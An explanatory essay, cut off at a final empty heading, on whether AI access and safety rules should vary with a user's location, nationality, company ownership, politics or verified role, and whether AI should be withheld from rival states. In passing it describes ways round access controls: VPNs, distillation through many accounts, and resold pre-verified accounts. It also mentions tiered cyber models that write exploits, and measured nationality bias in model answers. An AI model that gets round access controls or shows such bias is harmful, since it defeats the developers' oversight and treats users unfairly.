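# Should AI safety rules depend on a user's country or politics, and should rivals share what they know?

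## The two questions and the five ways a rule can depend on the user

AI developers, and the governments that oversee them, set rules about who may use an AI model and what it will help with. Some of these rules depend on the user's country, nationality or employer. A Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa may have been affected by one in October 2026. He paid for Claude, the American company Anthropic's chatbot, and used it for programming, work and personal projects. When Anthropic asked him to prove his identity, he uploaded his Russian passport and immediately lost his account, the exiled Russian news outlet Meduza reported in *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). New Zealand is on Anthropic's list of supported countries, which doesn't mention nationality. It is uncertain whether the passport was the cause. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude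 Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone explained such closures.

A rule could use any of several facts about this man to decide whether the model helps him. He is in New Zealand and is a Russian citizen. He may work for a company, in which case the rule could consider who owns it. He presumably has political opinions, which may or may not favour the Russian government. The rule could also consider his trade or what he asks the model to do. Whether he gets help may change depending on which of these facts the rule uses.

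His case belongs to the question of whether rules should vary with who is asking. A separate question is whether knowledge should pass between rival states. A rival state is one that a developer's home government treats as a strategic competitor or adversary. If an American laboratory learned how to stop a model from deceiving its operators, a Chinese laboratory that learned the same thing would run safer models, and perhaps stronger ones too. Answering one question does not settle the other, because a government could treat every individual user alike and still keep its laboratories' findings secret, and a company could refuse Chinese customers while publishing all of its safety research.

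### Rules about requests and rules about people

A safety restriction is a rule or filter that stops a model from giving help judged dangerous. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, contains many such restrictions. Its universal standards apply to all users, and it limits how people use the product without excluding any industry as such. One restriction covers guidance and control software for weapons. Another, described in *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, is meant to keep Anthropic's models from finding new or better ways to break widely used cryptography. Neither restriction depends on the user's nationality. Anthropic enforces the policy partly with safeguards that block an answer as the model produces it, and partly by warning users, limiting their use or closing their accounts.

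An access rule determines who may use a model, regardless of what they ask. Anthropic keeps its access rules in the supported-regions policy, separate from its usage policy, and its consumer terms of service require users to comply with both. A user can break one policy without breaking the other. Someone in Auckland who asks for missile guidance code breaks only the usage policy, while someone in Moscow who asks for a soup recipe breaks only the supported-regions policy.

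According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), the access rules exclude people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered in one and their employees anywhere in the world, and companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake. Russia and China are both unsupported. Russian media reported the employee rule in November as a new ban, because Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) had set that month for its changes to take effect. Meduza compared the May and November versions of the country list and found them identical.

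The two kinds of rule overlap more than the two documents suggest. For example, a developer could write a safety rule that lets a model look for software flaws for hospital security staff but for no one else. Such a rule depends on both the request and the user, and much of the dispute is about rules like this.

### Knowledge, copies and borders

Dual-use knowledge can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A standard example is the discovery of a flaw in an encryption method, which a bank can use to replace the method and a thief can use to break it. Capability-relevant knowledge helps someone build or run a more powerful AI system, whether or not that was its purpose. Some knowledge is both. A better way of training a model to follow instructions might make it safer and also more useful to whoever runs it, including a rival's army. The encryption flaw is only dual-use, because knowing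 about it doesn't make anyone's AI more powerful.

People outside the developer can also obtain a model or copy its abilities. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, are public. These are the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission, and access rules can no longer be enforced. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and can control who uses the model. But a firm with access can still copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. The firm doesn't need stolen files to do this, only one or more accounts, possibly thousands. A developer's decision about whom to accept as a customer can therefore also affect what its rivals learn.

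In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are closed American ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. American access rules therefore govern the use of the most capable systems, but people they exclude can still get models that are nearly as capable.

Export controls are an older tool for controlling what crosses a border. They are laws that restrict the transfer of goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign destinations or foreign people. The main US controls are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers. The bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* counts any shipment or transmission out of the country as an export. It also counts the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the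 United States, which the regulations call a deemed export. A conversation can count as a release, and so can letting a foreign person inspect an item if the inspection reveals the technology.

The law treats the knowledge as released to the foreigner's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A parallel rule on deemed reexports covers foreigners in third countries. It would apply to the man in New Zealand, who says he has neither citizenship nor permanent residency there. Unless an exception applied, an engineer who showed him controlled American source code in Auckland would be treated as having sent it to Russia. If New Zealand later made him a permanent resident, showing him the code would from then on count as a release to New Zealand.

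Deemed exports raise both questions, because the law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country. The regulations also contain a large exemption, which covers published information and software, the results of fundamental research, and whatever a university teaches in its catalogue courses. So for knowledge, as opposed to goods, the most important choice is often whether to publish, which the holder makes before any licence application.

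It is unclear how these export controls apply to a chatbot. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the compiled form in which programs run, and an ordinary subscriber receives neither the model's source code nor its weights. Even so, in June 2026 the US government used export-control authority to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of such authority against a particular frontier model.

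### The five grounds

Nobody can observe what a user will do with an answer, or what a government will later force that user to do. A rule that depends on the user therefore uses a fact the developer can check as a sign of what the user will do. Such a rule can use five kinds of fact: location, nationality, the ownership of the user's organisation, political affiliation and verified role.

Location means where the user physically is. Developers usually infer it from the network address, which users can disguise with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country. Location is meant to indicate which state has power over the user and which laws bind the developer when it serves that place. Anthropic cites legal, regulatory and security risks as its reasons for excluding regions. Under a strict location rule, a Russian who emigrates to a supported country would gain access on arrival.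 In practice, a past location may still count. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* lists creating an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban after an identity check. An emigrant who signed up before leaving Russia could be banned on that ground without any rule about passports, though the company had not commented on the closures by the end of October.

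Nationality means citizenship, which the developer reads from a document. It is meant to indicate loyalty, or the hold a state keeps over citizens abroad through their families, their property and their need to return one day. American export law comes close to stating this reasoning. When someone's status is uncertain, the Bureau of Industry and Security says in *Deemed exports* that it will look at where their family, professional, financial and employment ties are stronger. Checking citizenship is a quick substitute for that inquiry, but the result depends on the document. Anthropic's identity check accepts driving licences as well as passports, and a New Zealand licence would not have shown the same man's connection to Russia. Anthropic's published rules do not list nationality as a ground for denying access. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*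 (2026), some holders of Chinese passports reported losing access after a check, while others reported keeping it.

Under an ownership rule, the developer considers who controls the user's organisation rather than the user personally. Anthropic added this ground in September 2025, in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). The rule excludes organisations controlled from an unsupported region through ownership, wherever they operate, including any that are more than half owned, directly or through intermediaries, by companies headquartered there. A company's place of registration belongs under the same ground, since it also describes the employer. Ownership is meant to indicate legal compulsion. Anthropic argues that a state such as China can require companies under its control to hand over data or work with its intelligence services, and that the private wishes of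 the staff make little difference. Anthropic also cites distillation and competition with American and allied firms. The concern about competition is partly commercial, and a reader can accept the argument about compulsion without sharing it.

Political affiliation covers party membership, work for a party or a government, declared opinions, and whatever a model might guess from the conversation. A rule based on affiliation would treat it as a sign of what the user wants to do with the help. Anthropic's published access criteria don't include it. They mention authoritarian regions and advancing democratic interests, but these concern the politics of states, so a dissident in Moscow and an official of the ruling party are both refused. The company's usage policy restricts conduct, whatever the user's affiliation. After finding that state media, government propaganda offices and commercial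 firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts, Anthropic gathered its rules against deceptive campaigns into one section, which applies whether the aim is political or commercial.

A verified role is a profession or purpose that the user has proved, for example with an employer's confirmation or a professional licence. It is meant to indicate a legitimate need, and it also gives the developer somebody to hold to account. It usually widens access for those who pass, whereas the other grounds shut people out. The structure of Anthropic's two June 2026 models suits this kind of rule. Greenberg Traurig explains that Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards, while Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went to a more limited group. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), OpenAI applies a related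 check from 20 November 2026 to outside services that give their users direct access to its models.

### Four people, five answers

Four cases show how much the grounds differ: the Russian in New Zealand using a personal account, a China-born engineer at an American laboratory, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm, and an American citizen living in the United States who intends to do harm. For this comparison, the location rule excludes users in Russia and China, and the ownership rule excludes organisations with majority owners there, much as Anthropic's rules do. The nationality rule excludes Russians and Chinese, as determined by the American export test of most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The political rule, which is invented, excludes supporters of the Russian and Chinese governments. The role rule doesn't affect ordinary access but lifts some safety restrictions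 for people who prove that they defend computer networks.

| Does the rule let them in? | Location | Nationality | Ownership | Political affiliation | Verified role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian citizen in New Zealand | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on his views | Ordinary access |
| Chinese-born engineer at an American laboratory | Yes | Yes with US citizenship or permanent residency, otherwise no | Yes | Depends on the engineer's views | Wider access if the job is network defence |
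| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese firm | Yes | Depends on each employee | No | Unclear whose views would count | Wider access if it proves a defensive role |
| American who intends harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly yes | Ordinary access, or wider with genuine credentials |

Only a rule based on nationality would be certain to exclude the Russian. Nothing in the reports suggests that he wanted anything harmful, so the argument for excluding him has to be either that the Russian state might make him do harm or that he is hard to tell apart from someone with harmful aims.

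The export test depends on the engineer's legal status, not place of birth. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that its deemed-export rules do not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents. An engineer on a temporary visa therefore becomes exempt on the day permanent residence is granted, despite having the same knowledge and the same relatives in China as the day before. A bright line has some merit, because a laboratory can apply it without investigating anyone's family, but this one measures the engineer's commitment to the United States rather than China's leverage over the engineer. An order against every foreign national, if that means everyone without American citizenship, would on its face also cover the permanent residents whom the older rules exempt.

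The ownership rule was made for cases like the Singapore subsidiary. Anthropic said that companies from restricted regions kept reaching its services through subsidiaries in other countries, and The Decoder cites a *Financial Times* report on the growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore. The ownership rule covers subsidiaries that a location rule would miss, but it also excludes a Singaporean accountant who works at one.

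The American passes every test that concerns countries. A rule based on political affiliation would not stop him either, unless he also supports a foreign cause. If he really works in network security, the verified-role rule makes him more dangerous by lifting restrictions that would have stopped him. Only the ordinary safety restriction, which is based on what he asks for, stands in his way. Country-based rules cannot replace it, because every country, including the one that writes the rules, has harmful people.

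This does not refute the ownership rule, which Anthropic aimed at a different danger. A firm can do much of the work of distilling a model with questions about algebra, contract law and debugging, which would pass any filter for dangerous content. If copying by a rival's companies is a serious risk, the developer therefore has to look at who is asking, or at patterns across many requests.

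## The argument for withholding AI from people and firms in a rival state

The bluntest response to the fear of copying, or of what a foreign army might do with a model, is to refuse everyone who lives in a rival state or works for its companies. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Some governments would use advanced AI for military advantage or to repress people.
2. Those governments can compel firms under their law to hand over data and cooperate.
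3. A user's location, or the ownership of the user's organisation, is the best available sign of exposure to that compulsion.
4. Refusing these users slows the rival state enough to matter.
5. The loss to harmless people is smaller than the harm avoided.

If all five premises hold, a developer should turn these users away, and a government may reasonably order it to. If any one of them is false, the argument fails. For example, if the rival's army can get equally good help from a model built at home, refusal slows nobody, and harmless customers lose something for no gain. Premises 3 and 4 mostly raise factual questions about evasion and copying. The others also raise moral questions, because they may count against friendly governments too and because they require weighing the interests of people who have done nothing wrong against other goals.

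### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic made most of this argument when it adopted its ownership rule in September 2025. Besides its point about legal compulsion, it warned that firms under Chinese control could use Claude to build applications that eventually serve hostile military and intelligence services. It also called for strong export controls in the same announcement, so it saw the rule as part of a wider effort to slow authoritarian states. It did not discuss what the refused customers would lose, so it did not defend premise 5.

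The lawyer Nicholas Cook, quoted in Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, called Anthropic's ban the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major US AI company. It could affect firms including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. The Decoder put Anthropic's lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and an Anthropic executive expected competitors to gain some of that business. These losses make simple protectionism a less likely motive, although a firm may accept a loss now to hold back a competitor later.

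Anthropic set its threshold at majority ownership, while American law uses lower ones. The Treasury Department extends its financial sanctions to any company in which sanctioned people hold 50 per cent or more, so an evenly split joint venture would meet the Treasury's threshold but not Anthropic's. The 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or see it banned sets the threshold at 20 per cent. A low threshold catches firms that a state can influence through a small stake, as when a Chinese state fund took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary in 2021 and gained a board seat. But it also catches firms that merely have a passive Chinese shareholder.

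The wording in force since 12 November 2026 is broader. It counts shares held by individuals as well as by companies, and according to EconoTimes it covers entities that people or organisations there control without owning a majority. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, and the 2025 text already referred to ownership structures that put a company under foreign control. But an evenly split joint venture whose Chinese partner appoints the chief executive could have cited the 50 per cent figure in 2025 to argue that it was exempt, and that argument is much weaker now.

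The reports leave open whether the ownership rule covers shareholders who come from an unsupported region but live elsewhere. Meduza describes the relevant shareholders as people "from" unsupported regions, while EconoTimes describes them as people "there". If a founder with a Chinese passport lives in Singapore and owns 60 per cent of her own start-up, Meduza's wording would exclude the company but EconoTimes' would not. If Meduza's wording is right, the ownership rule includes a nationality rule for shareholders.

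The list of unsupported countries also includes some that aren't rivals. Sputnik's *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the Russian state news agency, names Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen alongside Russia and China. Since nobody fears that Yemen will overtake the American laboratories, fear of losing a technological race can't justify refusing a doctor in Sana'a. Sanctions law or the difficulty of doing business in a war zone probably explains the refusal better. Anthropic also cites legal and regulatory risks, but these are reasons for the company to protect itself, and the five premises don't support them.

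### OpenAI's rules for users and resellers

OpenAI also restricts access by location, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from China and other places it does not support. ChatGPT and Claude are both officially unavailable in China, though The Decoder notes that people reach them through VPNs. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said at the time that eligible business customers in China could keep using them. Anthropic's 2025 rule closed that kind of gap for Claude by covering organisations that get the model through a cloud service as well as direct customers.

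Under OpenAI's newer measure, anyone who runs a service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models needs the company's review and approval from 20 November 2026 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*, 2026). Typical examples are model routers, which pass each request to one of several models. Approved providers must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and enforce the rules consistently across their services. A company that only builds an OpenAI model into a feature of its own app does not need approval for that alone.

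Anthropic restricts access based on who owns the customer, while OpenAI checks how a middleman controls its customers. OpenAI's stated aim is to keep safeguards consistent wherever people reach its models, and none of the conditions that EconoTimes lists concerns ownership. The screening could still reduce resale into China. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who circumvent its rules may lose access, and a middleman that hid its customers' locations would risk that. The screening also gives OpenAI somebody to hold responsible for users it cannot see. A Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary, which Anthropic refuses outright, would not fail this check because of its parent.

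### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for holding China back well before the ownership rule. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported his support for technological sanctions, especially after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek surprised Silicon Valley with an advanced model. He explains his reasons at more length in his essays.

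In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei expects AI to favour health by its nature but sees no reason to expect it to favour democracy in the same way, so democracies would have to secure that outcome. He proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that gains a clear lead in AI, even if only a temporary one, by scaling up fast and delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. The coalition would use the lead to achieve military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the bargain than competing.

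*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) explains why even a delay could matter. Amodei expected that building AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips. If China couldn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Since AI can help to build better AI, he thought a short lead might become a lasting one. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes his fears of autonomous weapons, total surveillance and personalised propaganda if the wrong side wins. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might misuse AI in these ways, but he also includes democracies and AI companies, and he would forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home.

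Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued against the entente in *The hopium wars* (2024). Nobody yet knows how to control AI that far beyond human ability, he argued, so even a coalition that won the race to build it would lose control of it. If he is right, slowing China helps only when the coalition uses the time to make its own systems controllable.

The essays also only partly support the ownership rule. They mainly propose export controls on chips, which limit what a country can train. In the 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that he did not want to deny China or any other authoritarian country the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Chip controls are compatible with that wish, since a Chinese hospital without chips could still rent a finished American model. Anthropic's access rules deny it the model too. The essays support those rules only if one adds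 that the state can direct the hospital, so the army may end up using the hospital's account.

### Whether the first two premises prove too much

Some governments have already misused AI, which is good evidence that they would do so again. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang, the region of China where the state has detained vast numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The system behind the app flagged people for investigation for reasons as slight as using too much electricity or avoiding the front door. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into a tool for military intelligence. Anthropic wrote in October 2026 that its new usage policy drew on a year of observed misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

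But the United States also wants AI for military advantage. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. If seeking military advantage were enough reason to withhold AI from a government, Anthropic would have to refuse its own. So premise 1 needs to be narrowed to say that some governments would use the advantage to attack or dominate others, or to crush dissent at home. That requires a judgement about particular regimes, and Beijing does not accept Washington's. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes drawing ideological lines, or forming exclusive groups, to obstruct other countries' development of AI. From that point of view, the entente is itself a bid for domination, and Amodei's talk of military superiority does little to counter that suspicion.

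Premise 2 has the same difficulty. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The US Supreme Court relied on such duties in January 2025 when it upheld the TikTok law. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had argued that the duty applies only "in accordance with law" and does not oblige a firm to plant back doors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied in 2019 that a Chinese firm has no realistic means of resisting the party-state, whatever the statute allows. Clarke's answer seems right to me as far as it goes, but it makes the argument depend on the absence of anyone who could enforce the law's limits rather than on the law's text.

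American law compels firms as well. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act obliges American communications companies to help the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad, and usually to keep that help secret. The government has also put direct pressure on AI developers. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic called the June order against foreign nationals disproportionate and complied by switching both models off worldwide. A French bank that applied premise 2 evenly would have to be wary of buying from any American developer.

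Defenders of the argument reply that compulsion in the United States differs from compulsion in China because American courts are independent and the press is free. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused publicly and contested the order in court, newspapers debated it for weeks, and the FBI withdrew after it found another way to unlock the phone. Anthropic could also refuse the Pentagon and criticise the June order openly. It is hard to imagine Alibaba refusing the People's Liberation Army or openly criticising its orders.

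The difference is real, but it protects Americans better than foreigners. The public learned how widely the government used Section 702 from documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, and the court that supervises the programme sits in secret. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no effective way to challenge American surveillance. The United States then set up a special court for their complaints, and a lower EU court accepted the new arrangement in 2025. These events support the defenders' argument, since a judgment changed what a powerful government did, but they also show that the ability to contest government compulsion is a matter of degree.

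If the case for refusal depends on how far a state can compel its companies, the lists of supported countries should reflect that, but they do so only loosely. Anthropic's 2025 list included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, where a company has little hope of defeating the security services in court. Amodei faced a version of this problem when he considered taking investment from the Gulf. In a 2025 memo that *Wired* obtained, he told his staff that it is hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. A defender can fairly answer that the Gulf states depend on American chips and are in no position to overtake anyone. But this changes the argument, because authoritarian compulsion then justifies refusal only if the user's state is also a serious competitor.

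### What outsiders owe people in a rival state

Some invented figures illustrate the comparison in premise 5. Suppose that ten in every 10,000 refused customers would have passed something useful to an army, but nine of them find another model, so refusal prevents only one transfer. The 9,990 harmless customers each lose the equivalent of $500 a year, or about $5 million together. Preventing the transfer could easily be worth that much if it would have helped to guide missiles, but not if it would only have improved the army's payroll system.

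Few figures are available, and EconoTimes found that Anthropic had released no total for identity checks or account closures by 12 November 2026. The harmless people who lose access also include some the rules may not have meant to exclude. One user passed a check on 31 October, faced a second on 12 November and lost the account. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, points out that Anthropic's usage policy now lets it act when it suspects a violation, whereas the previous version required it to learn of one. That clause covers misuse, not residence, but it too makes users bear more of the harm from mistakes.

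Adding up gains and losses may be the wrong way to decide, however, if the people denied AI have a right to its benefits. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. The Declaration is not a treaty, but the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (1966) is, and its article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. China, Russia and Iran are parties to the Covenant. The United States signed it in 1977 but has never ratified it.

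The UN committee that monitors the covenant said in its General Comment No. 25 (2020) that the benefits of science under article 15 include material products, such as vaccines and instruments, as well as scientific knowledge. An AI model that helps doctors interpret tumour scans seems to qualify. The committee also holds that states have duties beyond their borders, including duties to cooperate internationally and to regulate companies they control. States may limit the right, but only by law, for the general welfare in a democratic society, and in proportion to the aim. If several measures would work, they should choose the least restrictive.

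A blanket refusal struggles to meet that last condition. If a filter on dangerous requests would stop most of the harm, refusing a whole population is hard to defend as the mildest option. Defenders of refusal would say that no filter catches distillation or compelled handover, so a filter wouldn't prevent the same harms. They can also argue that the covenant binds states, so a company that declines to sell is not breaching it, and that a General Comment is non-binding guidance. A right to the benefits of science is also not a right to Claude in particular, just as a right to health care doesn't entitle a patient to one brand of medicine when an equivalent is available. The right does give people in a rival state a claim that somebody has to answer, and mere inconvenience or commercial advantage is a poor reason for refusing them.

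Cosmopolitan philosophers reach a similar position without relying on treaties. They hold that each person counts equally, regardless of birthplace. Peter Singer argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) that distance makes no moral difference to the duty to prevent suffering, and his reasoning also applies to national borders. A cosmopolitan who believed premises 1 to 4 might still refuse a million Chinese users to protect Uyghurs and Taiwanese, since the people with most to fear from an AI-equipped autocracy include its own subjects and its neighbours. But a cosmopolitan can't give the refused users' losses less weight because they are foreign. OpenAI (2026) restates in its public policy agenda that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and a company that takes this literally should explain how the 1.4 billion people of China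 will benefit.

The opposing view is that people may favour their fellow citizens. David Miller, a British political philosopher, argues in *On Nationality* (1995) that shared membership of a nation creates special obligations, much as a family does. Robert Goodin gave a more modest defence in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). He argued that everyone has the same general duties to everyone, and that states divide up those duties as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. A Chinese patient's claims then fall first on the Chinese government, but if it fails to meet them, other states still have a duty to help.

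Neither defence lets a government treat foreigners however it likes. Goodin observed that states often treat foreigners more carefully than citizens, since they may tax and conscript their own people but not their neighbour's. Partiality is most plausible as a reason to give compatriots more help, and much weaker as a reason to harm outsiders. It therefore matters whether refusing to serve someone harms them or merely fails to help them. A developer that never offered its product in Russia has only withheld a benefit. Closing the account of someone who has built a year's work around the product is closer to harm, and so is a government stopping willing sellers from serving willing buyers.

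The first premise is also in tension with the fifth. Citizens of a democracy share some responsibility for what their government does because they can vote it out, but people under a dictatorship can't. So the more repressive a rival state is, the more reason there is to fear its use of AI, but the weaker the case for making its people bear the consequences.

### Iranian airliners

Iran's airlines show what can happen when one state withholds technology that civilians in another depend on. The United States banned almost all trade with Iran in 1995. The ban covers spare parts and even European aircraft, since an Airbus falls under American controls if more than a tenth of its value is American content. Iranian airlines kept old planes flying with black-market parts and bought or leased Soviet-designed planes. In a paper for the 2007 assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization,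 the UN agency for air transport, Iran argued that the sanctions endangered passengers and violated the agency's founding treaty.

US sanctions regulations on Iran allow the Treasury to license goods, services and technology for the safety of civil aviation, case by case. Under an interim nuclear deal in 2014, Boeing sold Iran's national airline manuals, drawings, navigation charts and data for about $120,000, and General Electric received permission to overhaul 18 engines it had sold in the 1970s. After the full nuclear agreement of 2015, Iran Air ordered 180 Boeing and Airbus jets. Three had arrived when the United States left the agreement in May 2018 and revoked the licences.

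The deaths caused by the sanctions are hard to count. In February 2018 an ageing Iran Aseman Airlines turboprop hit a mountain, killing all 66 people on board. The plane had recently returned to service after years on the ground, which many Iranians blamed on the shortage of parts. Investigators mainly blamed the crew, who had descended too low in icy cloud. Terrain, training and oversight all contribute to Iran's poor air safety record, but newer aircraft with better warning systems would have made some crew mistakes less deadly.

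The American fears also had a basis in fact. In 2011 the Treasury sanctioned Mahan Air, a private Iranian airline, for carrying fighters, weapons and money for the Revolutionary Guards. In 2015 it sanctioned an Iraqi airline for helping Mahan acquire nine aircraft. So the carrier with the closest military ties got planes despite the ban, while passengers on other airlines kept flying in old ones.

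The case is evidence against premise 5 when the withheld item mainly keeps people alive. Even a government determined to isolate Iran accepted that passengers had a claim to safe aircraft, but it honoured that claim unreliably because each licence depended on the politics of the moment. A standing exemption for safety would have served passengers better. Such an exemption is harder to define for AI because a chatbot account, unlike a landing-gear part, can be used for almost anything. A manual that explains how to avoid a particular failure is easier to separate from the rest of the technology.

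### A cancer researcher in Shanghai

A hypothetical researcher at a public hospital in Shanghai engineers viruses to attack tumours. A researcher doing the same work in Boston might trigger a model's filters against biological weapons, but could then apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which Rijo describes as a route to adjusted safeguards for customers who meet its criteria. The Shanghai researcher cannot get that far, because she is in an unsupported region and the published rules list no exception by profession. The US National Institutes of Health imposed a similar barrier in April 2025, when it barred institutions in China and five other countries from its controlled databases, including detailed records of American cancer patients.

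She can still use Chinese models. The Decoder lists Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM among them, and the best are only months behind the American ones. She therefore loses the difference between a very good assistant and the best one, which may be small for drafting a paper and large for a hard problem in protein design. But the army has the same Chinese models, so if they reduce her loss under premise 5, they also reduce the delay that premise 4 requires. To keep both premises, one must believe that a few months matter more in a military contest, where only relative position counts, than in medicine. That may be true, but China had about 2.6 million cancer deaths in 2022, so even a small delay in a useful treatment would mean many more deaths.

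Some of those who lose would be Americans, so even someone who cares only about compatriots has to count the treatments that won't reach them. For example, in the 1980s Wang Zhenyi and colleagues at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai treated a rapidly fatal leukaemia with a derivative of vitamin A. All 24 patients in their 1988 report went into complete remission, and doctors around the world now use the drug in a combination that cures most patients.

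Premise 2 makes it hard for Anthropic to make an exception for her, because the state that can compel the researcher can also compel the hospital that vouches for her. Through no fault of hers, a letter from a Shanghai hospital is weaker evidence than one from Boston. Anthropic could still limit what anyone would gain from a false credential by capping the number of questions, which would make large-scale distillation slow, and by keeping the filters for weapons and hacking in place. An army that took over her account would then get an oncology assistant that answers a limited number of questions. If that is the worst likely outcome, refusing her does more harm than it prevents, and premise 5 fails in her case even if it holds for ByteDance.

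## The argument for the same safety rules for everyone

If the Shanghai researcher moved to Boston, she would ask a model the same questions about viruses that attack tumours, and the correct answers would be the same. People who favour identity-blind rules, which ignore who the user is, can point to cases like hers. They also argue that a dangerous answer is dangerous whoever receives it. Most people of any nationality intend no harm, so a rule against one nationality mainly hurts harmless people. A model also can't check what users say about themselves, so a rule that relies on this rewards liars. They conclude that restrictions should depend on the request and not the person, so that a model would refuse to give anyone a recipe for nerve gas but would help anyone with a tax form.

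The claim about dangerous answers is most convincing when an answer is easy to pass on and catastrophic if misused. A chemist in Ohio who obtained a complete method for making a nerve agent could publish it, sell it or lose the laptop that held it, so knowing the chemist's nationality would not make the answer safe to give. Hardly any honest user needs a chatbot to supply such a method, so refusing everyone does little harm.

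### The hospital and the army

Other requests are harder to judge. Suppose a hospital asks a model how to break into its infusion pumps, which feed drugs into patients' veins, so it can fix security flaws before anyone exploits them. An army planning to attack an enemy's hospitals could send the same request. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish the two, so under a single rule the model must either refuse both or help both.

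OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives a real example of one request with two right answers. OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to write a working attack on a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With its ordinary safeguards, the model declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner to find affected systems. With the safeguards for verified network defenders, it wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on. When asked to attack a live website, the defenders' version also declined, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, complied. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the difference between these users was what they had permission to do.

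This example shows that danger can depend on the recipient. It gives less support to rules based on nationality, because the hospital and the army differ in purpose, and China and the United States both have hospitals and armies. Huxiu's *Claude封号简史* (2026), a Chinese history of Anthropic's account closures, mentions that Dario Amodei once described a rule based on purpose. In February 2025 he told the newsletter ChinaTalk that a developer could offer China AI services for work such as drug discovery and energy production while restricting military uses.

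A rule based on a user's purpose requires some way to check that purpose, because an army can type that it is a hospital. If a model relaxes its safety rules for anyone who mentions a ward round, those rules protect nobody. The model may also respond differently to hints of a user's nationality, even when no rule tells it to, a bias that researchers have measured. The developer can make checks that the model can't, such as telephoning an employer or inspecting a licence. Because the developer can also inspect a passport, the difficulty of checking justifies distrusting what users type but doesn't justify ignoring nationality.

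Even a genuine document shows only who opened the account. According to Huxiu, *Wired* found in June 2026 that sellers on the messaging app Telegram were offering Claude accounts that had supposedly passed Anthropic's identity check.

### Barring one country: an invented example

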